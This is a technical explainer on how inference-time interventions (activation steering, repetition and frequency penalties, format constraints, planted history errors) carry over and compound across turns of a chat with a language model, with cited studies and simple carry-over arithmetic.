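# How inference-time interventions compound over long multi-turn conversations

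## How a change in one reply reaches the next

An inference-time intervention is a change that a developer makes to a language model's behaviour while the model runs, without changing its weights (the numbers set during training). Examples include banning a word and adding an instruction to the conversation. An intervention may also have side effects, meaning changes other than the one the developer wanted, such as repetition, clumsy sentences or wrong answers. Side effects matter more in a chat than in a single answer because each reply becomes part of the input to the next. A side effect in the first turn (one user message and the model's reply) could still affect the twentieth, depending on how the model produces text and what carries over between turns.

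### How a chat model produces a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Nearly all current models are transformers, stacks of layers that hold a long list of numbers, an activation, for every token in the text. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, give the standard description. Each layer updates a token's activation in two steps: attention mixes in information from earlier tokens, and a second operation then transforms each token's activation on its own. After the last layer the model converts the final activation into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token:

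p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely tokens. The program draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Most developers limit which tokens can be drawn. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026), a study of steering on mathematics problems, used a temperature of 0.6 and allowed only the 20 most probable tokens, cut further to the smallest group that held 95% of the probability. Other experiments always take the most probable token. With either method, the choice is final and every later token depends on it.

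The model retains no memory between turns. *SwiftCache* (2026), a paper on running chat models efficiently, explains that each turn is a separate request whose prompt consists of all the earlier text plus the user's new message. Anthropic's developer guide, *Using the Messages API*, adds that developers can write the earlier replies in that history themselves instead of using the model's, which matters for experiments.

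Processing the whole history afresh at every turn would waste a great deal of work, and the key-value cache avoids it. In attention, every token has a key k and a value v at each layer, and the token that the model is currently processing has a query q. The output is an average of the values, weighted by how well each key fits the query:

output = Σ a(j)·v(j) / Σ a(j), with a(j) = exp(q·k(j)/√d)

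where d is the length of the key. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they stay the same as the conversation grows, and the server can store them. They take up room: *Jenga* (2025) puts the cache for 10,000 tokens at about 1.2 gigabytes for Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model. Reuse is nonetheless the normal case. *SARP* (2026), a paper on storing such caches, cites a measurement in which 95.7% of the input tokens in sessions with two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, came from the cache. Reuse stops at the first token that differs, so, as OpenAI warns developers, summarising or rewriting earlier turns forces the server to recompute what follows.

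### What developers change

Decoding rules act on the last step, the choice of token. Vitenko tested a rule that banned a reasoning model from starting paragraphs with any of eight words, including "Wait" and "But", that it tends to use when it starts checking its own work. On one geometry problem, the words disappeared, but as a side effect the model kept checking its work in Chinese.

Activation steering acts earlier, inside the layers. The developer looks for a direction in the space of activations that goes with some trait, usually by taking the average activation on texts that show the trait and subtracting the average on texts that do not. The program then adds a multiple of that direction while the model writes. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, use the form

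h′ = h + α‖h‖v

where h is the activation, v the direction scaled to length one, and α the strength. Multiplying by ‖h‖, the length of h, makes the same α mean roughly the same thing in different layers and models.

Inserted instructions change only the text that the model reads. The most familiar is the system prompt, which comes at the start of the conversation and is usually hidden from the user. Anthropic also lets developers add a system message partway through, with the same authority. Output filters are separate checks that inspect a reply after the model has written it and can block it or replace it with a refusal.

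### Three routes to the next turn

When one of these interventions changes the reply at turn t, the most obvious way for the change to reach turn t+1 is the text path. The changed reply stays in the context (all the text the model reads before it writes the next reply), so it influences the next reply even if the developer has since switched the intervention off. This applies to any intervention that leaves a changed reply in the history.

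In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much earlier replies matter. They took finished conversations from five models on six kinds of task, replaced every reply but the last with the word "Acknowledged", left the user's messages unchanged and had the model write its final reply again. The average score rose only slightly, from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the effect varied widely between tasks. Scores rose by 0.223 on function-calling tasks and fell by 0.133 on programming tasks. On tasks that a model either passes or fails, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failures into passes and 195 of 1,329 passes into failures. Placeholders padded to the length of the original replies had almost the same effect, so shorter text does not explain the changes. The text of earlier replies therefore carries useful material as well as mistakes, and removing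 it can make the final reply worse.

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, looked for mistakes that carry over from a model's earlier replies. In one example, a user asks for code that plots data with one method and then switches to another, and a setting from the first method causes a bug in the second. An AI judge found similar carry-over in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2, or 14.3%. When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with filler of the same length and had the model answer again, all 96 cases in the three most common categories disappeared. This rules out length alone as the cause. The result is otherwise a little less impressive than it sounds, because an error can hardly carry over from a reply that has been removed. In one of the new answers, the model apologised for the "unrelated garbage text" in its earlier replies, which suggests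 that a model treats any text in the assistant's turns as its own work.

The cache path is narrower because it requires an intervention that alters activations directly, producing altered internal states that the server stores and reuses. A decoding rule has no effect by this path, since the keys and values depend only on which tokens are in the text, however the program chose them. An instruction that the developer later deletes also has no effect by this path, provided the server matches prefixes exactly, because the deletion changes the prefix and makes the server recompute the states.

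Steering affects later tokens through the model's key-value cache. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (Belitsky, Kopiczko et al., 2025) describes how an edit at one layer alters the layers above it, whose keys and values go into the cache. Later tokens draw on those keys and values, and the program then edits the later tokens too. Small changes can build up into what the paper calls "oversteering", which reduces quality. The paper's own method avoids this by editing the cache once, before the model starts to write.

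Vitenko measured how much steering affects later tokens through the cache, using 789 answers (1.93 million tokens) that a model had produced with steering at paragraph breaks. Vitenko ran each answer through the model twice with identical tokens, once with the steering and once without, and compared the probability of every token. Since the text was the same, any difference away from the steered positions had to come from the cache. The median ratio between the two probabilities was 793 directly after a steered break and 1.00 everywhere else, where 99.1% of ratios were between 0.8 and 1.2 and only 30 tokens had ratios above 10. Steering could therefore affect later tokens through the cache, but in this test it had almost no effect on them. The steering touched only about 1% of the tokens, within single answers, so the result may not hold for methods that edit every token for many turns. Vitenko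 suggests that the sparse schedule may be why the edits did not add up.

Whether altered states last into the next turn also depends on the server. If the stored states have expired and the server recomputes them with steering off, the change can reach the next turn only through the text. A server could also reuse steered states for a request that is meant to be unsteered. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, the documentation of a widely used open-source server, says that ordinary caching does not change a model's outputs. But the server finds stored states by their tokens plus a few extras, such as the identity of an attached image, and the documentation does not list steering vectors among those extras. Anyone who steers only some requests on such a server would be wise to keep the steered and unsteered caches separate, which vLLM allows through a label on each request.

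A change usually travels by the text path and the cache path at once. In one example, Zhu and Zhu steered only the last token of a request for drug-making instructions. The model opened with "Sorry" and went on to refuse, with no further steering. The altered state of that token was in the cache and the word "Sorry" was in the text, and either could have kept the refusal going. Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that they cannot tell from their experiments which did.

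The remaining route is through the user. Someone who gets a vague answer may ask again more sharply, pick up the model's wording or give up, so their next message differs from the one they would otherwise have sent. The user's reaction could reduce a side effect, as when they correct a mistake, or amplify it. Experimenters often remove this route on purpose. Li and colleagues replayed recorded user messages and note that their results leave out any adaptation by the user. Xenos and colleagues fixed the follow-up questions in advance. Fixed messages allow a clean comparison between methods, but they don't show how strongly real people would amplify or correct what they read.

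### A simple model of carry-over

Some arithmetic helps in reading the evidence. Let x(t) be the size of the side effect at turn t, compared with the same conversation without the intervention. Let d be what the intervention adds afresh at each turn, and let c be the carry-over, the fraction of one turn's side effect that passes on to the next by whatever route. Then

x(t+1) = c·x(t) + d

Starting from x = 0, with d equal to 2 points (two percentage points of accuracy, say), the side effect develops as follows:

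| Carry-over c | After 1 turn | After 5 turns | After 10 turns | After 20 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| 1.1 | 2 | 12.2 | 31.9 | about 115 |

When c is at least 0 but less than 1, the side effect levels off at d/(1 − c). This limit is 4 points when c is 0.5 and 20 points when c is 0.9, so carry-over can do considerable damage even when the side effect stops growing. At c = 1, nothing fades and each turn adds another d. Above 1, each turn also amplifies the effect it receives from the previous one. The single-turn column has the same value in every row, so these cases can't be distinguished by testing one reply.

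The same equation applies when the developer turns the intervention off and d drops to zero. With c at 0.5, a side effect of 4 points falls to 2, then to 1, and soon disappears. With c at 1, it stays at 4, and with c above 1, it keeps growing even though the intervention is off.

This is only an aid to thinking. A score out of 100 cannot fall by 115 points, so real side effects must level off. There is also no reason for c to be the same at every turn, and a single value averages over any differences. Li and colleagues took 237 conversations that had gone wrong and replaced one earlier reply at a time. On average, the replacement made no difference at 57.6% of positions, improved the outcome at 31.5% and made it worse at 10.8%.

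The equation separates three patterns that people lump together as compounding. In the first, an intervention lowers the score of every reply by 2 points. The total loss grows with the conversation, but the twentieth reply is no worse than the first, and c is zero. In the second, risk adds up because there are more turns. If every reply has an independent 2% chance of a serious error, the chance of at least one such error over 20 turns is 33%, although the risk per reply stays the same. The third is feedback, where the twentieth reply is worse because the intervention acted in the nineteen before it. Only feedback requires c above zero, and only feedback is compounding in the strict sense. Cleaning up the conversation history can interrupt feedback, but to remove a constant loss the developer has to change the intervention itself.

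### Why an untouched conversation is needed for comparison

Models perform worse in long conversations even without an intervention. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) compared 15 models on tasks that arrived either complete in one message or in pieces over several turns. Performance was 39% lower on average when tasks arrived in pieces. The models' best-case ability fell only a little. Most of the drop came from unreliability, a wider gap between good and bad runs, as models guessed at a solution early and then relied on that guess. Li and colleagues (2026) used the same set-up, and scores still fell for all five of their models, by amounts ranging from 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.224 for Qwen3-14B on a scale from 0 to 1. Both studies hold information back by design, so the figures reflect piecemeal instructions at least as much as conversation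 length.

Some metrics also drift over a conversation. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) measures repetition as the share of four-token sequences in a reply that already appeared in an earlier turn. That share tends to rise as the history grows because there is more text to match, so the study reports unsteered conversations alongside the steered ones. If a steered model repeats itself more at turn 10 than at turn 1, steering may not be the cause. The evidence for an effect of steering is a gap between the steered and unsteered conversations at the same turn, and whether that gap widens.

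## Decoding rules: repetition loops, repetition penalties and format constraints

The smallest feedback loop occurs inside a single reply. Once a model writes a sentence, that sentence joins the context and makes the model more likely to write it again. Researchers can measure this token by token, so the evidence is cleaner than for whole conversations. Developers counter these loops with decoding rules. Some of these rules depend on how often a word has already appeared, so they could become stronger as a chat gets longer.

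### Why likely text repeats itself

Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at every step. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2020) showed that this works badly for open-ended writing. People often use words that a model would rate as unlikely, so text that always follows the most probable path is bland by comparison, and it often ends up repeating one phrase endlessly. Researchers call this collapse into repetition or incoherence "degeneration". Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, now usually called top-p, which draws at random from the smallest group of tokens whose combined probability reaches a set threshold, such as 90%.

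People rarely write the same sentence twice in a row, so it is odd that language models are likely to do so. In Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the rate is about 0.02%. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) looked for the reason using a 750-million-parameter model they had trained on that collection. They put up to 100 copies of a sentence into the context by hand and recorded the probability of each token in each copy. For example, they would compare the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". They tested 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens.

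One earlier copy of a sentence was enough to raise the probability of more than 90% of its tokens. Further copies almost always raised it again, until it levelled off at a ceiling. Xu and colleagues call this the self-reinforcement effect. It occurred even with the random strings, but sentences that were more probable to begin with climbed faster and higher. Greedy decoding produces these high-probability sentences, which are the most susceptible to looping. The effect carried over from one repeat to the next grows until the probability reaches its ceiling.

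The researchers typed in the copies themselves, so the effect needs only words in the context and is a pure case of the text path. It may be weaker between turns, because the next sentence in the experiment came directly after the copies, while in a chat the user's message separates them.

The remedy that Xu and colleagues propose, DITTO, changes the model's training. They build artificial texts that consist of one sentence repeated over and over, and train the model on them with the loss

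loss = −log(1 − |p(n) − λ·p(n−1)|)

where p(n) is the probability of a token in the nth copy. Training pushes this number down, and it reaches zero when each copy is λ times as probable as the one before. With λ at 0.5, the model learns to halve the probability at every repeat. Under greedy decoding, the share of four-word sequences that were repeats fell from 44.2% to 22.0%, and the share of repeated sentences fell from 14.5% to 2.85%. The model also became slightly better at predicting real text. Human writing scores 1.1% on the first measure. But with top-p at 0.9, the untreated model already scored 1.4%, so for this model random sampling did far more against repetition than retraining did.

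### Where self-reinforcement comes from

Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, attributed repetition to the training data. They sorted the texts in each of five datasets by how repetitive they were, split each dataset into six equal parts and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetition, and their output was more than ten times as repetitive as their training data.

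A direct test of the cause hid repeated phrases from the attention mechanism during training, a method called repetition dropout. The share of repeated word pairs in greedy output fell from 47.1% to 9.8%. Hiding the same number of random tokens lowered it only to 38.3%. Repetition dropout also made the model worse at predicting real text, with perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rising from 22.0 to 28.3, so copying is partly useful for prediction.

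This gives a different reading of the results from Xu and colleagues. Real articles keep returning to their subject, so a model predicts them better if it raises the probability of words that have already appeared. When Li, Lan and colleagues hid the earlier uses of topic words, the model's probability for the next use dropped noticeably, while hiding earlier uses of grammatical words made little difference. On this account, self-reinforcement is a by-product of learning from repetitive text, and DITTO works because it penalises repetition in the training data. Li, Lan and colleagues also retested DITTO and found a much smaller benefit, with repeated word pairs falling from 47.1% to 44.2%, but the two teams used different models and prompts, so the gap is hard to interpret.

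A small experiment by Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, supports the data explanation. They trained a transformer on walks through small graphs, in which the walker sometimes returns to the start. When one training example in a thousand was a walk that went back and forth forever, each return to the start made the model more likely to return again, until the probability approached 1. Without those examples, the probability stayed roughly constant. A small amount of repetition in the training data can therefore be enough to create self-reinforcement, at least in a toy model.

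Training data can hardly explain all repetition, though. In *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) started 17 models from random pairs of tokens and repeatedly chose the most probable next token, with only the last two tokens as context. Pythia-160M fell into repeating a single token forever from 43% of the starting points and GPT-Neo-125M from 5%, although both are transformers of similar size trained on the same collection of text. Vera Zúñiga adds that a comparison between trained models cannot refute an experiment that changed the training data, and that nine tokens of extra context change the results a great deal.

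The two explanations are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Training data seems to explain much of why models learn to copy. Self-reinforcement, in which a repeat already in the context makes further repeats more likely, matters more for compounding, and neither side disputes that it happens.

### How often current models loop

Chat training can make loops rarer or more common, depending on the training examples. When Li, Lan and colleagues trained Llama 2 on a common set of instructions and answers, the share of repeated word pairs fell from 47.8% to 15.1%. It rose to 54.1% when they used instructions they had built from Wikipedia text.

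Loops still occur in open models. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemma 4 models for long factual lists under ordinary sampling settings. The smallest model looped in 7 of 8 runs when asked for the 88 constellations. In one run, the first 47 entries were mostly right and the remaining 41 were all "Volans". The largest model looped in 5 of 8 runs when asked for the episodes of *The Wire* with its reasoning mode on, and in none with it off. The team had picked these prompts because they cause loops. On reworded and new prompts with fresh random seeds, 46 of 384 runs (12%) looped.

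Loop rates are lower on everyday tasks and vary widely with the kind of text. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) found loops in none of Qwen3-4B's answers to prose-writing prompts and in 7% of Llama-3.1-8B's. For structured output such as JSON (a standard data format), tables and logs, the rates were 21% for Qwen3-4B and 16% for Llama-3.1-8B. On scanned Portuguese documents, *DharmaOCR* (Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) recorded loops on 5.65% of pages for Qwen3-VL-8B and 11.69% for GLM-OCR, a smaller specialised model. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) had models write on no set topic and found degenerate text in 6.8% of generations, with rates from 1.9% for the DeepSeek family to 10.3% for Qwen.

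Repetition loops have returned in a new form with reasoning models, because these models write long chains of thought in which going back over a step is normal. On competition mathematics with greedy decoding, Pipis and colleagues found loops in 76% of answers from a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output and 37% of answers from a 32-billion-parameter model trained the same way. They conclude that larger models loop less. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) found no significant link between looping and model size on a benchmark designed to provoke loops, so the pattern may depend on the task.

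Nearly all of these figures come from open models. Cardoso and colleagues also scored GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on their documents but give no loop rates for them. We shouldn't assume that the strongest commercial models loop nearly as often.

### When a loop has no exit

Decoding rules can also make a loop harder to leave. Chen and Wang start from the observation that, as long as a loop continues, every next token is known in advance. The chance of completing one more copy is therefore just the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

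Q = q(1) · q(2) · … · q(L)

where L is the length of the repeated passage. Take a passage of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 95%. The chance of another full copy is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, and the chance of ten more is about 1 in 28,500. With the probabilities fixed at that level, the model would soon wander off.

With top-p set to 0.9, the program keeps only the top token if its probability is 95%, so the 36% chance becomes a certainty. Chen and Wang call such a loop locked. They repeated sentences and short passages in the context up to 200 times, much as Xu and colleagues had done, but tested 11 newer models. With top-p at 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the passages stayed locked through the last ten copies, depending on the model, compared with none under plain sampling from all tokens.

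In practice, the lock is only part of the problem. In another test on structured output, Chen and Wang turned top-p off and kept the temperature at 0.6. Loops ran to the length limit in 53 of 360 answers from Qwen3-4B and 40 of 360 from Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 59 and 54 under the default settings. Turning top-p off gives the model only a tiny chance of escaping a loop, so the answer can reach the length limit first. Raising the temperature to 1 helped much more, reducing the counts to 24 and zero.

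Pipis and colleagues found that raising the temperature largely eliminates loops, but small models still write much longer answers than the larger models they learned from. They describe temperature as a stopgap because the model has still not learned which step makes progress. Activation steering can also cause loops (see "Steering at every turn").

### Penalties and what they damage

The usual remedy is to lower the logits of tokens that have already appeared. The repetition penalty, which most open inference software offers, uses a single factor θ greater than 1:

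z′ = z/θ if z ≥ 0, and z′ = z·θ if z < 0

It acts on every token that has appeared at least once, however often. Presence and frequency penalties subtract instead of dividing. Combining the two forms that *MAGA-Bench* (2026) sets out gives

z′ = z − α·[n > 0] − β·n

where n is the number of times the token has appeared and [n > 0] is 1 if it has appeared at all and 0 if it has not. The presence penalty α is a one-off charge, while the frequency penalty β grows with every use.

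Hollows (2026), in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, describes a flaw in the repetition penalty. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the model's probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. But the penalty's effect depends on where zero falls on the logit scale, so the same setting has a different effect in every model. With the penalty parameter θ at 1.3, a token with a logit of 20 loses 4.6 points, while a token with a logit of 5 loses only 1.2. Hollows ran five models twice, first with 5 added to every logit and then with 5 subtracted. The outputs were identical without the penalty, but with it between 58% and 96% of the tokens differed, largely because one early change alters the text that follows.

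A repetition penalty also damages text that needs repetition. JSON must reuse its quotation marks, commas and brackets, and the penalty applies to them just as it does to a loop. On 200 real JSON formats, a 7-billion-parameter coding model produced valid output 97% of the time without a penalty, 95.5% at 1.1 and 23% at 1.3. A setting of 1.1 is more typical, and is the default in Ollama, a popular program for running models at home. Lazaridis and colleagues saw a similar breakdown in one of the smaller Gemma 4 models at 1.3. In 22 of 30 attempts at a program in the language Rust, the code ran to the length limit while its syntax got worse and worse, and the model replaced the command `writeln!` with an invented `writable!`. Refusals turned into "I cannot help with thus". The researchers saw no damage to the code at 1.15, and none in their Rust tests of the largest model.

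A mild penalty, on the other hand, may fail to stop a loop that has already taken hold. Suppose that top-p is 0.9 and the penalty can never subtract more than D from a logit. Chen and Wang show that a token then stays locked once its probability reaches

σ(logit(0.9) + D)

where logit turns a probability into log-odds and σ turns it back. For D of 1, 2 and 3, the threshold is 96.1%, 98.5% and 99.45%. After 200 copies, the median token in their test passages was above 99.7% in every model. A presence penalty of 1 accordingly left at least 77% of the passages locked in ten of the eleven models. A frequency penalty of 0.5 left none locked when it counted the whole context. When it counted only the last 64 tokens, the default in the program llama.cpp, the count could not rise far enough, and more than half the passages stayed locked in the same ten models.

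So a penalty that reliably ends loops has to keep growing, and a growing penalty also hits repetition that the text needs. The DRY sampler is the clearest case. It looks for the longest passage that the next token would copy word for word, and once that passage is m tokens long, with m at least 2, it subtracts

0.8 · 1.75^(m−2)

When a match is ten tokens long, DRY subtracts about 70 points from the score of the token that would extend it, which effectively bans that token. To protect formatting, DRY restarts the match at each new line, colon, quotation mark or asterisk. Chen and Wang found that this lets some loops continue, because loops made of short pieces never build up a long match. DRY left 61% of test loops locked when their longest unbroken piece had six tokens, and 0.2% when it had eight. It also lowered accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks by 2.5 to 14.2 points, because derivations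 reuse the same expressions.

They fix the gap with a term that counts how often the same continuation has followed the same 24 tokens and triples the penalty with each recurrence. Adding this term to DRY cut the number of structured answers that looped to the length limit from 150 in 1,800 to none. Using it in place of DRY's matching rule left one such answer and brought mathematics accuracy back to normal. Neither version works well when users want repetition. When a prompt asked for a word-for-word copy, success fell from above 90% to about 10% with DRY, with or without the extra term. The counting term alone recovered about half of the loss on a stricter copying test. People who work with a chatbot on code or a document often ask for the same text again with one change, and such requests might well run into this problem.

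### Which penalties count earlier turns

A penalty grows over a conversation only if the software counts the prompt, which holds the earlier turns, as well as the new reply. According to vLLM's *sampling params* documentation, the presence and frequency penalties count only the text generated so far, so they start from zero with every reply. vLLM's repetition penalty also covers the prompt, including earlier messages from both the user and the model.

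In the code that Hollows reprints, Hugging Face's repetition penalty applies to every token in the input, including earlier turns. By default, llama.cpp counts only the last 64 tokens, so earlier turns drop out of the count within the first few sentences of a reply unless the developer widens the window. For OpenAI's service, Eye AI's *Parameter details*, a second-hand copy of the company's explanation, defines the count as how often a token "was sampled prior to the current position", which leaves unclear whether replies from earlier requests count.

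The choice matters most for the frequency penalty. Suppose a word comes up ten times in every reply, in a chat about a contract, for instance, where the word is "tenant". With β at 0.2 and a count that covers the whole history, the penalty at the start of each turn is as follows:

| Turn | Earlier uses | Subtracted from the logit | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 7.4 |
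| 3 | 20 | 4 | 55 |
| 4 | 30 | 6 | 403 |
| 5 | 40 | 8 | 2,981 |

After 40 uses, the penalty lowers the word's odds relative to an unused word by a factor of about 3,000, even though the setting looks negligible in the first reply. At a temperature of 0.6, the factor is about 600,000 if the program subtracts the penalty before dividing by the temperature. Restarting the count with each reply prevents this build-up across turns, although a very long reply could still use a common word such as "the" 40 times.

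The effect grows with the length of the chat, but it does not compound in the strict sense, because penalizing the word in the first four turns keeps its count down in the fifth. The same penalty switched on for the first time at turn 5 would probably have a harsher effect in that turn than if it had been on from the start. In the carry-over equation, d rises from turn to turn, while c may be slightly negative.

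The repetition penalty is the same however often a token has appeared, but the list of penalised tokens grows over a long chat. By the tenth turn it probably contains most common words, which favours words that have not yet appeared, including rare synonyms and words like `writable!`. These substitutes could compound. Once an odd word is in the history, self-reinforcement makes the model more likely to use it again, while the penalty makes it less likely. Which effect is stronger would depend on the setting.

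### Forcing a format

Some decoding rules ban tokens outright. In grammar-constrained decoding, the developer supplies formal rules for valid output, such as those of JSON. At every step, the program assigns zero probability to any token that would break these rules and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1. A finished answer is therefore certain to have the right form.

The rescaling has a less obvious effect on which answer comes out. Ideally, the program would choose among valid answers in proportion to the probability that the model gives them:

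p(y) / p(valid)

where p(y) is the model's probability for the whole answer y and p(valid) is the total for all valid answers. What the program actually samples from is

p(y) / (Z(1) · Z(2) · … · Z(L))

where Z(t) is the total probability of the allowed tokens at step t. The two would agree if the product of the Zs were the same for every answer. It isn't, because the tokens that the grammar allows, and their probabilities, depend on what came before.

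Suppose a model begins its answer with A nine times out of ten and with B otherwise. Its continuation almost always breaks the grammar after A but never after B.

| First token | Model's probability | Chance of a valid ending | Ideal share | Share under the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1% | 8% | 90% |
| B | 10% | 100% | 92% | 10% |

Both first tokens are allowed, so the program doesn't block A. It then forces the model into an ending to which the model assigns very low probability. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes this distortion and proposes a correction. The method samples many answers, tracks how much probability falls on forbidden text after each opening, and lowers the chance of that opening accordingly. With enough samples, it converges on the ideal distribution, but drawing that many for every message in a live chat would take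 a lot of computation.

The evidence is mixed on whether requiring a format makes a model's answers worse. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that models reasoned less well when they had to answer in formats such as JSON, and that stricter formats tended to do more harm, though a format could help on classification tasks. The company behind Outlines, a tool for constrained decoding, replied that the prompts for the formatted answers had been poor. When it reran the same reasoning tasks with better prompts, constrained answers scored higher than free ones. The company sells this technology, but Geng and colleagues (2025) also found small gains of up to about 4% from constrained decoding when they tested several tools in *JSONSchemaBench*.

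Much of the disagreement seems to come from whether the format leaves room for reasoning. A format with room only for the final answer makes the model commit before it has worked anything out. *CRANE* (Banerjee et al., 2025) let the model reason freely and applied the grammar only to the parts that needed it. On symbolic reasoning tasks, this raised accuracy by up to ten percentage points over both fully constrained and unconstrained answers. Format limits can hurt reasoning, but a developer can avoid most of the harm by giving the model space to reason.

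Format constraints don't prevent loops either. Chen and Wang point out that a grammar guarantees well-formed output but doesn't stop the model from writing the same valid record repeatedly, and they found the most loops in structured text. Adding a repetition penalty could make matters worse. The grammar would block broken brackets and commas, so the damage Hollows measured might appear in the contents instead, where a validity check would miss it.

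These experiments all measure single replies, so the effects of penalties and format rules on later turns described here are inferences from how the rules work. It would be fairly easy to test them directly by running the same chats with no penalty, with a frequency penalty that counts the whole history, and with one that starts afresh at each reply, then comparing the wording and accuracy at turn 10. A fourth set of chats, with the whole-history penalty switched on only at turn 10, would separate the effect of a high count from the effect of earlier penalised replies.

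## Errors planted in the conversation history

Repetition loops show that a model's own words can affect what it writes later in the same reply. Showing that a flawed reply harms later turns is harder, because conversations that went wrong may also have had other problems, such as a harder task or less clear user messages. Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping the user's messages, replacing the model's earlier answers with ones that contain a chosen share of errors, and measuring how well the model does on the next turn.

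### The running-sum experiment

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) reports the cleanest version of this experiment, using a very easy task. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each paired with an integer between −99 and 99. At every turn the user sends one word, and the model has to look up its number, add it to a running total and reply with only the new total. Of the seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in the main test, all but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. The models were nearly perfect at lookups alone and at additions alone, so the difficulty seems to be doing both while keeping track of a total.

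A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Otherwise a single slip would make every later answer wrong, and the results would mostly show old mistakes being carried forward. Accuracy per turn still fell as the conversation went on, so the models were making new mistakes more often.

The growing length of the context and the mistakes in it were both likely causes of the drop in accuracy. To separate them, Sinha and colleagues filled the history with artificial answers in the usual format, controlled the error rate and measured accuracy at turn 100. With no errors in the history, accuracy was still lower than at turn 1, which is the effect of length. As the share of planted errors rose, accuracy fell further, although the history was just as long. They call this second effect self-conditioning, and it is a form of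 feedback because earlier errors make later ones more likely.

Model size helped with only one of the two causes. With an error-free history, larger models did better at turn 100, and three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were close to perfect. But the accuracy of these three dropped steadily as the planted error rate rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is the downside of learning from examples in the prompt. In their explanation, models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, which after a string of wrong answers is another wrong answer, and larger models are better at doing this.

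The researchers also read failed runs from three tests of AI agents, looking for agents that kept repeating or building on earlier mistakes. They estimate that this happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). These figures are rough because they rely on judgement and nobody reran the tasks with a corrected history.

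### What a constant error rate would look like

A falling success rate is not in itself evidence of feedback. Suppose that a model gets each turn right with probability p, whatever happened before. The chance of t turns without a mistake is then

p^t

and the number of turns at which this chance drops to one half, the horizon, is

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

The horizon is about 69 turns for p = 0.99 and about 693 for p = 0.999, so a gain that hardly shows up in a single-turn test makes the horizon ten times as long.

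The formula doesn't hold when the error rate rises. If the rate starts at 1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points each turn, the chance of a flawless run is 0.99 × 0.989 × 0.988 and so on. It falls below one half at turn 29, when the error rate is still only 3.8%, instead of at turn 69 with a constant 1% rate. A test of only the first turn would show a 99% success rate in either case.

The rewritten history makes it possible to estimate how fast the error rate should rise. Suppose, as a simplification, that the chance of a mistake is

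e = a + b·s

where a is the error rate with a clean history, s is the share of earlier replies that are wrong, and b is the strength of the feedback. Planting different error rates and measuring accuracy at the same turn gives b as the slope. If the model then runs on its own replies and b is below 1, the error rate moves towards a/(1 − b), which has the same form as the limit in the carry-over equation. With a at 1%, the limit is 2% for b = 0.5 and 10% for b = 0.9. In the second case, the error rate would be only about 4.7% at turn 100, because the correct replies from early on keep the share of errors low. So strong feedback can look fairly mild even in a long test.

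### The older dispute over exposure bias

Researchers had already debated whether a model's error rate stays constant or grows within a single text. A language model learns to continue text written by people, but when it writes, it has to continue its own. This mismatch is called exposure bias. The worry is that after one mistake, the model has to continue text unlike its training data, and so makes more mistakes.

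Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, put limits on the damage with a result from imitation learning, in which a program learns by copying an expert. If the average error per step is ε when the model continues human text, then its total error R over T steps of its own text satisfies

Tε ≤ R ≤ T²ε

The lower limit applies if mistakes have no effect on later steps, and the upper limit applies if each mistake can spoil every step after it. For 100 steps and an ε of 0.01, the total is between 1 and 100, so the theory barely narrows it down.

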